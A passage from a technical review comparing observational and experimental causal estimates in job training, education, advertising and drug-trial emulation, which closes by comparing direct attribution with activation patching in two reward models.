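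In one of LaLonde's comparisons, the pre-program test gives false reassurance. The comparison group was 118 PSID women who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working in 1976. They had earned $937 in 1975, compared with $895 for the trainees, and resembled them in schooling, race and marital status, though they were about seven years older. Seven methods gave estimates between $2,915 and $3,145, all more than $2,000 too high.

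The estimates were wrong because the survey women were a poor match for the experiment's controls. The controls' earnings rose from $877 in 1975 to $3,819 in 1979 without any help from the program, while the survey women's rose only from $937 to $1,602. Women who apply for a job program are probably more ready to return to work than other women on welfare, and a single year of low earnings doesn't reveal that difference. The seven methods gave estimates within $230 of each other because they all used the same comparison group.

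Imbens and Xu also point out that testing can rule out particularly poor estimators, but it gives no clear way to choose among the many others that fit the data reasonably well while resting on different assumptions.

### Unconfoundedness, overlap and balance

Later work concentrated less on the equation for earnings and more on whether the comparison group contains suitable people. In the notation that Imbens and Xu use, Y_i(1) stands for person i's earnings with the program and Y_i(0) for the same person's earnings without it. W_i is 1 for people who took part and 0 for everyone else, and X_i is the list of recorded covariates. The estimand is the average effect on people who took part:

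ATT = E[ Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) | W_i = 1 ]

Nobody can observe what the trainees would have earned without the program, so the analyst estimates a covariate-adjusted difference instead:

E[ Y_i | W_i = 1 ] − E{ E[ Y_i | W_i = 0, X_i ] | W_i = 1 }

The second term is the average earnings of untreated people with each set of characteristics, weighted by how common those characteristics are among the trainees. Suppose eight of ten trainees are dropouts, and the ten earn $6,000 on average after the program. A survey has 20 dropouts who average $4,000 and 80 graduates who average $12,000. The survey average is $10,400, so the raw difference is −$4,400. Weighting the survey men to match the trainees' mix of dropouts and graduates gives 0.8 × 4,000 + 0.2 × 12,000 = $5,600, and the adjusted difference is +$400.

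This equals the ATT only under *unconfoundedness*:

W_i ⊥ Y_i(0) | X_i

In words, among people with the same covariates, taking part is unrelated to what they would have earned without the program. If the dropouts who enrolled would have earned only $3,500 without the program, the true effect is $800, but the example's data stay the same, so no calculation on them could reveal the error.

The adjusted difference also requires *overlap*:

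Pr( W_i = 1 | X_i ) < 1

The untreated group must include some people like each kind of trainee. If the survey included no school dropouts, there would be no data on the average outcome for untreated dropouts, and a regression would extrapolate it from people who had finished school.

*Balance* means that the covariates have the same distribution in both groups:

Pr( X_i | W_i = 1 ) = Pr( X_i | W_i = 0 )

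A lottery produces balance on average, but with survey data the analyst has to create balance by weighting or selecting the untreated people. The example has overlap without balance because the survey includes both dropouts and graduates, but in the wrong proportions.

With ten covariates, exact counterparts are rare. The *propensity score* reduces the covariates to one number, the probability that a person with covariates x belongs to the treated group:

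e(x) = Pr( W_i = 1 | X_i = x )

In the example, the propensity score is 8/28, or 0.29, for dropouts and 2/82, or 0.02, for graduates. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that, among people with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. They also proved that if unconfoundedness holds given all the covariates, it holds given the score alone. An analyst can therefore compare people with similar scores instead of matching them on every covariate.

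*Trimming* drops people whose scores have few or no counterparts in the other group. This reduces precision less than one might expect. If earnings have the same variance, σ², in both groups, the variance of a difference in means is σ²(1/N_t + 1/N_c), where N_t and N_c are the numbers of treated and comparison people. Cutting nearly 16,000 comparison men to 185, one for each trainee, raises the standard error by only about 40 percent, because the small number of trainees already limited the precision.

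### A match with the benchmark

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, applied the propensity score to LaLonde's data on men. They considered one year of pre-program earnings too little, so they kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were also available, 185 trainees and 260 controls. The remaining trainees and controls were still comparable because this selection used only pre-program information. The benchmark rose to $1,794 because the program had a larger effect on men who joined early or had been unemployed beforehand.

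Dehejia and Wahba estimated the score with a logistic regression, sorted everyone into strata by score, and tested whether the covariates were balanced within each stratum. Where they were not, Dehejia and Wahba added squared terms and interactions to the regression and tested again. They did not use earnings after the program in this search. They then discarded every survey man who scored below the lowest-scoring trainee, which removed 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men and 1,333 of the 2,490 PSID men. Overlap was still thin at high scores, with 98 trainees but only 7 PSID men above 0.8.

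Comparing earnings within strata gave estimates of $1,608 with the PSID and $1,713 with the CPS. Matching each trainee to the survey man with the nearest score gave $1,691 with the PSID and $1,582 with the CPS. Ordinary regressions on the full surveys had given $731 and $972, respectively. The improvement is large, but the stratification and matching estimates all have standard errors above $1,000, and the matching used only 56 men from the PSID and 119 from the CPS, so it was probably partly luck that all four fell within $212 of the benchmark.

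The result also depended on including 1974 earnings. When Dehejia and Wahba left them out, the stratified estimates ranged from −$1,023 to $482 with three PSID comparison groups, but from $1,234 to $1,588 with three CPS groups. Dehejia and Wahba suggested that analysts treat such disagreement as a warning. If the covariates captured everything relevant, different comparison groups should give similar answers.

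### The dispute over the sample

In *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, Smith and Todd found that propensity-score matching estimates were highly sensitive to the variables in the score and to the sample. They reanalyzed LaLonde's original men, Dehejia and Wahba's subset, and a smaller subset of their own. In an earlier version of the paper, they expressed little support for the claim that matching is generally reliable. According to *A Simulation-Based Sensitivity Analysis for Matching Estimators*, they found that matching worked well only for a very specific subsample.

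Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had applied score formulas built for one sample to other samples, where the formulas left education, race or marital status unbalanced. Dehejia chose a new formula for each of the six combinations of sample and survey, again by testing for balance, then checked how the estimates changed under the formulas chosen for the other samples.

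| Sample | Trainees | Experiment | CPS estimate | PSID estimate | CPS, other formulas | PSID, other formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde | 297 | $886 | $880 | $863 | −$1,419 to −$473 | −$37 to $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | 185 | $1,794 | $1,589 | $1,869 | $1,283 to $1,867 | $1,313 to $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd | 108 | $2,717 | $2,705 | $2,711 | −$77 to $184 | $417 to $1,494 |

Four of the six estimates are within $23 of the benchmark, far closer than they should come given standard errors of $817 to $1,474. The six estimates alone are therefore weaker evidence of success than they appear. The last two columns deserve more weight. In LaLonde's sample, changing the formula could turn an estimated gain of $880 into an estimated loss of $1,419.

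The borrowed formulas might not balance the covariates, so Dehejia also ran a fairer check using the ten best-fitting formulas among those that substantially balanced them. The estimates clustered around the benchmark in the Dehejia–Wahba sample, but they missed it in LaLonde's sample and were about $1,000 too low in Smith and Todd's. Dehejia concluded that a researcher without the experiment would have trusted the estimates for the Dehejia–Wahba sample and rejected them for the other two.

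This is a more modest defense of matching than the original result suggested. Matching sometimes works, and an estimate that shifts under small changes to the formula is a warning sign that it hasn't. The warning sign was reliable in these three samples, but they all come from one program and contain many of the same men. A stable estimate also can't establish unconfoundedness, because every formula uses the same recorded covariates.

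### Agreement after trimming

Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the Dehejia–Wahba sample using ten covariates and a range of newer estimators. Some are *doubly robust*, meaning they combine a model of earnings with a model of the propensity score and require only one to be correct, though they still require unconfoundedness.

The raw differences in earnings were −$8,497 with the CPS and −$15,204 with the PSID. After adjustment, every estimate with the CPS was positive, and several were near the benchmark of $1,794. With the PSID, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420, depending on the method.

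An economist without the experiment would have to choose from that spread. One proposal is to simulate data that resemble the real data, with a known effect, and pick the estimator that recovers it best. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2019), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations*, tested two versions of this idea on the Supported Work data. Neither was better than picking at random for finding the least biased estimator, and both were often worse. In one case the chosen estimator's bias was on average at least 30 times that of the best one. One version assigns an imaginary treatment to untreated people according to their recorded covariates. Unconfoundedness then holds in the simulation by construction, so the simulation can't show which estimator is most biased when unconfoundedness fails in reality.

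Imbens and Xu dealt with the spread by trimming. They pooled each survey with the whole experimental sample and estimated every person's probability of being in the experiment. They dropped people with extreme probabilities and matched each remaining trainee to one man from the survey. They also trimmed the experimental controls in the same way to compute a new benchmark for the remaining trainees.

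With the CPS, 164 of the 185 trainees remained, the new benchmark was $1,911, and the estimates clustered around it. With the PSID, the estimates also moved closer together, but all of them were negative, while the new benchmark was $306. Chance could explain that gap, because the standard errors are large, but the pattern also appeared in LaLonde's original sample of men. Once overlap was adequate, most methods gave similar answers, and most of those answers were negative although the experiment had found a gain.

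Agreement among estimators after trimming suggests that they have all measured the covariate-adjusted difference well, but it is not evidence that this difference is the effect of the program. Observational estimates for a reward model can likewise agree with each other and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. In the three-component example above, direct attribution and the gradient estimate both gave component A a value of 2, but ablating A lowered the reward by only 0.5.

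Trimming also changes the estimand. The PSID benchmark fell from $1,794 to $306 because the trimmed sample contains different trainees, whom the program apparently helped much less. An estimate from a trimmed sample therefore needs a benchmark from the same sample.

### Correct averages and wrong individual effects

The program's operators reported a significant effect for former addicts and almost none for young participants. Imbens and Xu therefore also estimated a separate effect for each trainee's combination of covariates, once with the experimental controls as the comparison group and once with the survey men.

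In the full CPS sample, the doubly robust estimate of the average effect was close to the benchmark, but the estimates for individual trainees were not. Those estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the experimental controls. With the CPS men as controls, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of the trainees appeared to have lost money through the program. The average was still close to the benchmark because large errors in both directions largely canceled out.

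Trimming narrowed the range with the survey men to between −$2,877 and $5,758, against −$218 to $4,324 in the experiment, and the two sets of estimates now roughly agreed for individual trainees. After trimming, the PSID estimates still ran from −$5,088 to $1,571. Some of this scatter must be noise, since effects for narrow groups are hard to estimate even in an experiment, and Imbens and Xu's comparison doesn't include measures of uncertainty. But noise alone would not explain why the PSID estimates fall mostly on the low side.

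For a reward model, the counterpart of the average would be a reading that correctly gives a component's mean effect over a thousand responses. That could be enough to decide whether the component matters at all, but explaining why one response scored highly would require the reading to be right for that response.

### Placebo tests

Unconfoundedness is an assumption about earnings that nobody observed, so no test can confirm it directly. A *placebo test* checks one of its consequences by estimating an effect that is known to be zero. Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings as the outcome, which the training could not have affected because it came later. They removed 1975 earnings and employment from the covariates, trimmed the samples again, and ran the same estimators with the remaining covariates, which included 1974 earnings.

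The program had not yet begun, so its estimated effects should have been close to zero. They were with the experimental controls, but with the survey men every estimator produced a large loss in earnings. Trimming made the estimates more stable, but they remained statistically different from zero, even with the CPS men, who had reproduced the 1978 benchmark so well.

A failed placebo test leaves the main estimate without support but doesn't prove it wrong, because either of two problems could have caused the failure. Earnings in 1975 may be the missing confounder, in which case the main analysis is sound because it adjusts for them. Or trainees and survey men may differ in something unrecorded, such as perseverance, which would bias the main analysis too. Imbens and Xu regard the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's subsample with the CPS as an outlier in how well it recovers the benchmark,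 and they warn that its success may have given researchers false confidence.

The women's data show a similar pattern. With PSID women as the comparison group, many modern methods gave estimates close to the experimental average effect, though with large standard errors. But a placebo test on the number of children the women had in 1975 failed, and the estimated effects for different kinds of women did not match the experimental ones.

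Imbens and Xu also give an example that passes its placebo tests, a study of how the size of a lottery prize affected later earnings. It used a survey of people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. Winners of large and small prizes differed somewhat beforehand, perhaps because some had bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. But the data included six years of earnings before the win, so the analysts could adjust for some years and use others as placebo outcomes. The estimated effects on those earlier earnings were close to zero, as expected under unconfoundedness. LaLonde had only one year of earlier earnings for each person, and had to use it either to adjust the estimate or to test it.

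## Comparisons in education, advertising and medicine

The Supported Work data can show that an adjustment failed, but finding what successful adjustments have in common takes more than one program. In a 2008 review, Thomas Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong asked under what conditions experiments and observational studies agree. *Can Quasi-Experimental Evaluations That Rely on State Longitudinal Data Systems* (Unlu, Lauen and colleagues, 2021) describes the review as highly influential. Much of the later work tests the review's answer.

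### Three conditions for agreement

Cook, Shadish and Wong examined 12 recent within-study comparisons, only two of which concerned job training. In eight, the nonexperimental estimate came reasonably close to the experimental one. In two, it did so only under some analyses, and in the other two it did not. Each of the eight that came close met one of three conditions.

In three of them, a cutoff on a known score decided who got the program. A government might give a grant to every household below a set poverty score and to none above it. Households just below and just above the cutoff are nearly alike, so comparing them gives the effect of the grant at the cutoff. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

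In three others, the researchers chose whole comparison groups, such as schools or villages, that resembled the treated groups from the start, so they had less to adjust for statistically. Preferably, the groups were in the same area and had similar results on a pretest (a measure of the outcome taken before treatment).

In the last two, the groups clearly differed, but the researchers knew and had measured what determined who got the treatment. Diaz and Handa studied PROGRESA, a Mexican program that paid cash grants to poor families. They compared the experiment's control group with children in villages too well-off to qualify. Among the 13- to 16-year-olds, 58 percent of the comparison children were in school, against 48 percent of the controls. Diaz and Handa had data on the household characteristics that the program used to decide eligibility, and adjusting for these brought the comparison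 figure down to 48 percent. Adjusting only for variables found in almost any survey, such as age, sex and the household head's schooling, removed little of the gap.

The reviewers blamed the two failures on weak designs, which is plausible, since one lacked a pretest and the other drew its comparison students from different states. But they already knew how each comparison had turned out when they gave this explanation. Twelve cases can suggest conditions for agreement but are too few to test them.

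### Randomizing people to a randomized study

When survey respondents replace an experimental control group, they often differ from it in where they live, when they were questioned and which questions they answered. If the survey-based estimate disagrees with the experimental one, the cause may be a failed adjustment or one of these other differences. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to either a randomized or a nonrandomized experiment.

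They split 445 psychology students at random into two arms, using month of birth. The 235 students in one arm were randomly assigned a short lesson in mathematics or vocabulary, while the 210 in the other chose their lesson. Everyone attended the same scripted sessions and took the same test of both subjects, so the students in each lesson served as the comparison group for the other.

Among the students who chose, 79 took mathematics and 131 took vocabulary, and each group was already better at its chosen subject. The mathematics lesson therefore appeared to raise mathematics scores by 5.01 points, compared with 4.01 in the randomized arm. The vocabulary lesson appeared to raise vocabulary scores by 9.00 points, compared with 8.25. Before the lessons, the researchers had measured ability in both subjects, past grades, anxiety about mathematics and personality, among other things. An ordinary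 regression on these measures reduced the estimates to 3.85 for mathematics and 8.21 for vocabulary, removing 84 percent and 94 percent of the bias. Methods based on the propensity score removed between 58 and 96 percent.

The choice of covariates mattered much more than the choice of method. Stratifying on a propensity score built only from sex, age, marital status and ethnicity removed 17 percent of the bias for mathematics and 30 percent for vocabulary. The two groups were well balanced on those four variables, but balance is reassuring only if it includes the variables that drove the choice of lesson, and these four had little to do with it. The most useful single measure, especially for mathematics, was how much a student wanted to learn or avoid the subject, followed by the pretests.

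This is the cleanest test of adjustment in the literature covered here, but it was also an easy one because the lesson was brief, almost nobody dropped out, and the researchers could guess why a student would avoid algebra. Adjustment is harder for job training because people enter it for many more reasons, most of which aren't recorded in any survey.

### Pooling 39 comparisons

Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, pooled 39 within-study comparisons, 24 of them about academic achievement. They measured bias in units that allow comparison across outcomes:

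bias = (nonexperimental estimate − experimental estimate) / standard deviation of the outcome

They then sorted the estimates into eight designs, according to whether the study had a pretest, a local comparison group and rich covariates. A study had a pretest if it adjusted for or matched on an earlier measure of the outcome, or a close substitute. Its comparison group was local if the untreated people came from the same market as the treated ones, which in education meant the same school district. Its covariates were rich if they covered at least four areas, such as demographics, education, income and health.

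Zurovac and colleagues counted a bias within 0.10 standard deviations as tolerable. In education, a gain of that size moves a student from the median to the 54th percentile. The table gives the estimated chance that a new study would have tolerable bias when estimating a program's effect on one kind of outcome (the "hypothesis level").

| Design elements | Bayesian analysis | Non-Bayesian analysis |
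|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 10% |
| Rich covariates | 37% | 42% |
| Local group | 38% | 46% |
| Local group and rich covariates | 47% | 21% |
| Pretest | 55% | 63% |
| Pretest and rich covariates | 61% | 99% |
| Pretest and local group | 64% | 96% |
| All three | 69% | 99% |

In both analyses, every design with a pretest did better than every design without one. Once a study had a pretest and a local group, rich covariates added little.

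The two analyses agree on the best design but give it very different odds, 69 and 99 percent. If biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the chance of a tolerable one is

Φ( (0.10 − μ)/s ) − Φ( (−0.10 − μ)/s )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the design with all three elements, both analyses put the mean close to zero, at −0.01 and 0.01. But the Bayesian analysis puts the standard deviation at 0.10 and the other at 0.04. The formula then gives about 68 and 98 percent, close to the published figures, so nearly all of the disagreement concerns how much bias varies from one study to the next.

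The Bayesian estimate of that variation is larger because it includes more sources of uncertainty. Both analyses allow the average bias to differ between studies, but the Bayesian analysis also allows the spread of estimates within a study to differ and treats the size of that spread as uncertain. The Bayesian analysis suits someone who wants cautious odds for a new study in a new setting.

The analyses also handle sparse data differently. The non-Bayesian analysis estimates each design separately, while the Bayesian one pulls each design's estimate toward those of designs that share elements with it. This makes the estimates steadier but can hide real differences between designs. For studies with no design element, the estimated average bias is −0.47 in the non-Bayesian analysis and −0.10 in the Bayesian one.

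Some of the separate estimates look too optimistic. For the design with a pretest and rich covariates, the ten observed biases had a standard deviation of 0.22, and the largest was 0.49. The non-Bayesian analysis still gives that design a 99 percent chance of a tolerable bias, because it attributes nearly all the scatter to sampling error. The result for all three elements has better support, since its 17 observed biases all lay between −0.12 and 0.09.

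A larger problem is that confounders can distort both analyses, because the meta-analysis is itself a nonexperimental comparison of designs. Thirteen of the 39 studies tested only one design, 19 tested two, and none tested more than four, so the eight rows of the table describe different sets of studies, with different programs, outcomes and populations. If designs without a pretest came mostly from programs that people enter for complicated reasons, those designs would look worse even if a pretest made no difference. Zurovac and colleagues adjusted for four characteristics of the studies, but these cover only a few of the possible differences.

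The remedy is to try all eight designs on the same data. A mostly separate group of researchers later did this in six comparisons. According to Zurovac and colleagues, the results largely reproduced the ranking, and designs with all three elements had at least a 90 percent chance of a tolerable bias in both kinds of analysis. Six studies are few, but because each one tried every design, the difference between designs can't come from a difference between studies.

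Agreement was weaker for single estimates, which included results for particular subgroups and sites. For these, the chance that the best design's bias was tolerable fell to 59 percent in the Bayesian analysis and 86 percent in the other. As in the job-training data, a method can estimate an average effect well even when its estimates of the component effects are poor.

### When pretests and local groups help

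Waddington, Villar and Valentine (2022), in *Can Non-Randomised Studies of Interventions Provide Unbiased Effect Estimates?*, reviewed eight comparisons from low- and middle-income countries, mostly of cash grants. Estimates from matching on a few social and demographic variables differed from the benchmark by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, ignoring the direction of the error. The average difference was 0.28 with rich covariates, 0.20 with local comparison groups and 0.12 with a pretest. These categories overlap, and the pretest figure is based on only 14 estimates, but using a pretest again gave the smallest average error.

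Ignoring the direction of the errors matters here because local matching had errors of about 0.20 in both directions. With signs included, they canceled out to an average of −0.001.

Regression discontinuity did best. Across 173 estimates from four studies, it missed the experimental effect near the cutoff, which is the effect the design estimates, by an average of 0.05. It missed the experimental effect for everyone in the program by an average of 0.09, although that figure draws partly on other studies. Some of the apparent bias therefore comes from comparing effects on different groups. Waddington and colleagues also had at least some concerns about bias in all eight comparisons, so the benchmarks are imperfect too.

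Some outcomes happen only once, so a pretest isn't always available. Unlu and colleagues studied North Carolina's early colleges, which are small high schools where students can earn college credit. Nineteen of these schools had admitted applicants by lottery, which provided an experimental benchmark. The researchers replaced the lottery losers with other students from the state's records and estimated effects on six outcomes.

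Several nonexperimental models reproduced the benchmark for the three outcomes that had a natural pretest: English scores, absences and scores on the ACT, a college admission test. The other three outcomes had no natural pretest. For example, a student can't have graduated from high school before entering it. Only one model came close to the benchmark for graduation, and none did for repeating ninth grade. The estimates for being on track for college were too imprecise to show whether any model came close.

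Bias was larger for all six outcomes when Unlu and colleagues drew comparison students only from the early-college students' middle schools rather than from the whole state. They suggest that individual choice is the reason. If two students at the same middle school had the same grades and could both have applied to an early college, but only one did, they probably differ in ambition or family support, which the records don't contain. An equally ambitious student elsewhere may have had no early college nearby. A local comparison group can therefore increase bias when treatment depends on personal choice, though it helps when treatment depends on location.

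### Advertising experiments on Facebook

If an estimate fails because the analyst recorded too little about people, recording much more should help. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook and more than 5,000 features of each user. The median experiment covered about 7.4 million people.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly assigned an advertiser's target audience to a test group or a control group. The control group never saw the ad, while users in the test group saw it if they visited Facebook, the ad won an automated auction for space on their page, and they scrolled far enough. Random assignment gives an experimental benchmark for the ad's effect on users who saw it. For the nonexperimental estimates, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared users in the test group who saw the ad with those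 who didn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do.

People who are often online see more ads and also buy more online. Facebook also predicts which users are likely to do what the advertiser wants, and its auction favors showing them the ad.

The main method was *double machine learning*. One neural network predicts from the features who will see the ad, and another predicts who will buy. Each network makes predictions only for users outside its training data, and the method combines these predictions so that small errors in either network have little effect on the result. Like the estimators in the job-training studies, it requires unconfoundedness and overlap. Gordon and colleagues also tried stratifying on the propensity score.

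They report effects as *lift*, the increase caused by the ad as a percentage of what would have happened without it. If 1.2 percent of exposed users buy something and 1.0 percent would have bought it anyway, the lift is 20 percent.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
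| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

These figures are medians across experiments. Within single experiments, the median gap between double machine learning and the benchmark was 115, 103 and 57 percentage points for the three kinds of outcome. Double machine learning came closer to the benchmark than the raw comparison did in about four cases out of five, but it removed at least 80 percent of the bias in only 20 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the outcome.

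This result is troubling for the education findings because the Facebook data had versions of all three design elements. The features included up to a month of each user's earlier behavior on the same outcome, which is a pretest. The comparison users belonged to the same target audience at the same time, so the comparison group was about as local as possible. The covariates were far richer than in any school study.

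Gordon and colleagues blame the data rather than the models. The state of each auction, including rival bids and the latest predictions about the user, decides who sees an ad, and platforms don't normally store all of this. The pretest was also probably weaker than in education, where last year's test score predicts this year's well. Most people who buy from a company this month didn't buy from it last month. A correlation between a feature's activation and a reward model's score has a similar weakness, since adjusting for thousands of recorded properties of the text doesn't remove the influence of an unrecorded one.

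The two fields also judge errors by different standards. Suppose 0.4 percent of users would buy without seeing the ad, which is roughly what the median effects on final steps imply. The standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is about 0.063. An error of 57 percentage points of lift is then 0.57 × 0.004 = 0.0023, or about 0.04 standard deviations, which Zurovac and colleagues would have counted as tolerable. The same error would be disastrous for an advertiser, because a lift of 5 percent is only about 0.003 standard deviations. Agreement rates from different fields are therefore hard to interpret without the effect sizes and the tolerance used.

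#### Where the error was smaller

Gordon and colleagues also trained a model to predict each campaign's percentage error from its characteristics. The strongest predictor for both methods was the kind of audience. The error was smaller when a campaign sought new customers than when it targeted people who had probably already dealt with the company. Gordon and colleagues suspect that targeting the latter group introduces more selection for the methods to correct for.

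The error was also smaller when few people in the control group bought or clicked. If hardly anyone would act without the ad, preexisting differences between exposed and unexposed users can't distort the result much. Errors were generally smaller in larger test groups, and also in campaigns where fewer of the test users saw the ad, probably because this left more unexposed users for comparison.

The neural networks' predictive accuracy was a less reliable guide. For propensity-score strata, better prediction of who saw the ad went with smaller errors, but this didn't hold for double machine learning. Better prediction of the outcome didn't consistently go with a better estimate of the ad's effect either. A network can predict purchases very well from a user's habits without isolating the ad's contribution.

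These are all associations across campaigns, and the average error stayed high even in the favorable cases. They can help an advertiser decide where an experiment is most urgent, but not which campaigns don't need one.

### Imitating drug trials with insurance records

Insurance claims record which drugs patients collected and which illnesses they were later treated for. Researchers can use these records to imitate a drug trial. They write down the trial's entry criteria, treatments, outcome and follow-up period, then select insured patients who fit. In this method, called *target trial emulation*, researchers put most of their effort into matching the trial's question.

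The RCT-DUPLICATE consortium emulated 32 trials using three American insurance databases and published its results in JAMA in 2023. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, report a correlation of 0.82 between the consortium's estimates and the trial results. However, these trials were favorable cases for emulation, because the consortium chose ones whose main outcome, treatments and entry criteria were measurable in claims data, as *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* explains. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the correlation would be perfect even if every emulation doubled the true effect on the scale used.

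Agreement was higher for the trials that the consortium could imitate more closely. This was an exploratory analysis, done after the results were in, of eight possible differences between trial and emulation. In a later analysis of 29 of the trials, Heyard and colleagues found that three of these differences explained much of the disagreement:

- Some trials started treatment in hospital, but claims data don't show drugs given there.
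- Some trials made patients stop an existing drug when they entered, which would be unusual in ordinary care. The trial then measured the effect of the new treatment together with the effect of stopping the old one.
- Some drugs took effect only after a delay, and observational data are likely to miss part of such an effect.

The second difference arises because the trial and the emulation estimate the effects of different changes in treatment, much as direct attribution and patching measure different effects of a component. It has little to do with confounding, so better adjustment for patients' health wouldn't remove it.

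Wang and colleagues then looked beyond the consortium's selected trials, collecting 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between their results was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 in the 62 pairs with closely matched designs. A pair counted as closely matched if the emulation's comparison treatment and outcome measure were both at least adequate, at least one of them was good, and the emulation had none of four problems, three of which Heyard and colleagues identified.

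They also counted the pairs whose estimates differed by no more than chance would explain. These included 54 of the 62 close pairs, or 87 percent, and their totals imply 30 of the other 44, or 68 percent. This test is lenient when estimates are imprecise. For example, a trial might find that a drug cuts the rate of heart attacks by 20 percent while the emulation finds a 10 percent increase. If both estimates have a standard error of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, the difference is only 1.5 times its standard error, so the pair counts as agreeing.

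Emulations that matched a trial's question more closely therefore agreed more closely with its result, and there is a clear reason to expect this. But the closeness of the match was not randomized, and trials that are easy to imitate may be easier in other ways, such as having outcomes that doctors record reliably. The larger review is also not a fully independent replication of the first finding, because it took its criteria from the consortium's work and includes the consortium's trials.

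Older comparisons show that observational studies can disagree widely with trials when they aren't designed to copy a particular one. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* draws on 29 reviews that compared observational studies with trials. The median ratio of observational to trial estimates was 0.92, close to agreement. But 43.2 percent of the comparisons showed extreme differences, and 17.6 percent showed statistically significant differences with the estimates pointing in opposite directions.

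### Which checks predicted agreement

| Check | Evidence from these fields | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods estimate the same effect | Close drug-trial emulations agreed with the trial in 87% of pairs, against 68% of the rest (Wang and colleagues) | Fairly strong, with a clear reason behind it, but closeness was not randomized |
| A known cutoff decides who is treated | Average miss of 0.05 standard deviations (Waddington and colleagues) | Strong near the cutoff, from four studies |
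| The covariates include what drove the choice of treatment | Full covariates removed 84–94% of the bias by regression; four demographic variables removed 17–30% by stratification (Shadish and colleagues) | Strong, but from one short laboratory experiment |
| A pretest of the outcome | Chance of a tolerable bias of 55–69% with one and 26–47% without, in the Bayesian analysis (Zurovac and colleagues) | Strong in education; not sufficient in advertising |
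| A local comparison group | Helped in most pooled designs (Zurovac and colleagues) but increased bias for all six early-college outcomes (Unlu and colleagues) | Mixed; depends on how people come to be treated |
| A large number of covariates | Over 5,000 features left large errors (Gordon and colleagues) | Weak |
| Many untreated cases to compare with | Errors were smaller when fewer users saw the ad (Gordon and colleagues) | Weak; errors remained large |
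| Balance on the recorded covariates | Good balance on four demographic variables left most of the bias (Shadish and colleagues) | Weak unless the covariates are the right ones |
| Accurate prediction of the outcome | No consistent link with smaller errors (Gordon and colleagues) | None found |

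## Direct attribution against patching in reward models

Nadaf appears to have published the only component-by-component comparison of direct attribution with patching in reward models, and it uses a single preference pair for each of three qualities. Education researchers, by contrast, had 39 within-study comparisons to pool. Direct attribution and patching hardly agreed in Nadaf's comparison, but some of the disagreement may come from how the patches worked rather than from the reward models.

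### Six rank correlations

Nadaf studied Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, both of which have 64 sublayers, using preference pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Nadaf computed direct attributions for 200 pairs on each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety) but patched only the first pair for each. The patching used noising, which inserts activations from the dispreferred run into the preferred run.

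To compare the methods, Nadaf ranked the 64 sublayers by the absolute size of their attribution and again by the absolute size of their patching effect. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Quality | Skywork | p-value | ArmoRM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
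| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

Four of the six correlations are negative, including all three with p-values below 0.05. The other two are positive, although Nadaf describes the correlations as never positive on the library's project page.

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers had the largest attributions. The last layer's MLP contributed 5.60 reward points, the second-to-last 1.90 and the third-to-last 0.91. The largest patching effects came from the first layer's MLP (30.31 points), the second layer's MLP (11.53) and the first layer's attention sublayer (6.09). The late MLPs had patching effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the largest patching effects, between 13 and 16 points, came from three attention sublayers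 in the first half of the network.

The attribution result is well established. In both models and for all three qualities, the last MLP had one of the ten largest attributions in at least 192 of 200 pairs. The patching result comes from one pair per quality.

The patches also cast doubt on two conclusions that Nadaf drew from readings alone. One is that Skywork appears to assemble its preference near the output, because when its residual stream is projected onto w after each layer, the gap between the two responses reaches half its final size only about 90 percent of the way through the network. But the projection detects a difference only once it lies along w. Component E in the three-component example wrote nothing along the head's direction and still determined the whole reward, and the attention sublayers that mattered on the correctness pair may do something similar.

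Nadaf also found that the ten components with the largest attributions in Skywork were nearly the same for every quality, and concluded that the model uses one set of components throughout. In the patching results, however, the top sublayers for the helpfulness pair were entirely different from those for the correctness pair. Two pairs are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support a single shared mechanism.

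### How much the correlations can show

Some disagreement was to be expected, since attribution measures direct effects and patching measures total ones.

Attribution and patching also differ in the token positions they cover. Attribution counts only a sublayer's output at the final token, which the reward head uses to compute the score. Patching replaces the sublayer's output throughout the response, and later attention sublayers can carry those changes to the final token. A sublayer that affects the score mainly through earlier tokens will therefore rank low on attribution and high on patching. Patching only the final token would remove this mismatch, but Nadaf leaves patching at chosen positions to future work.

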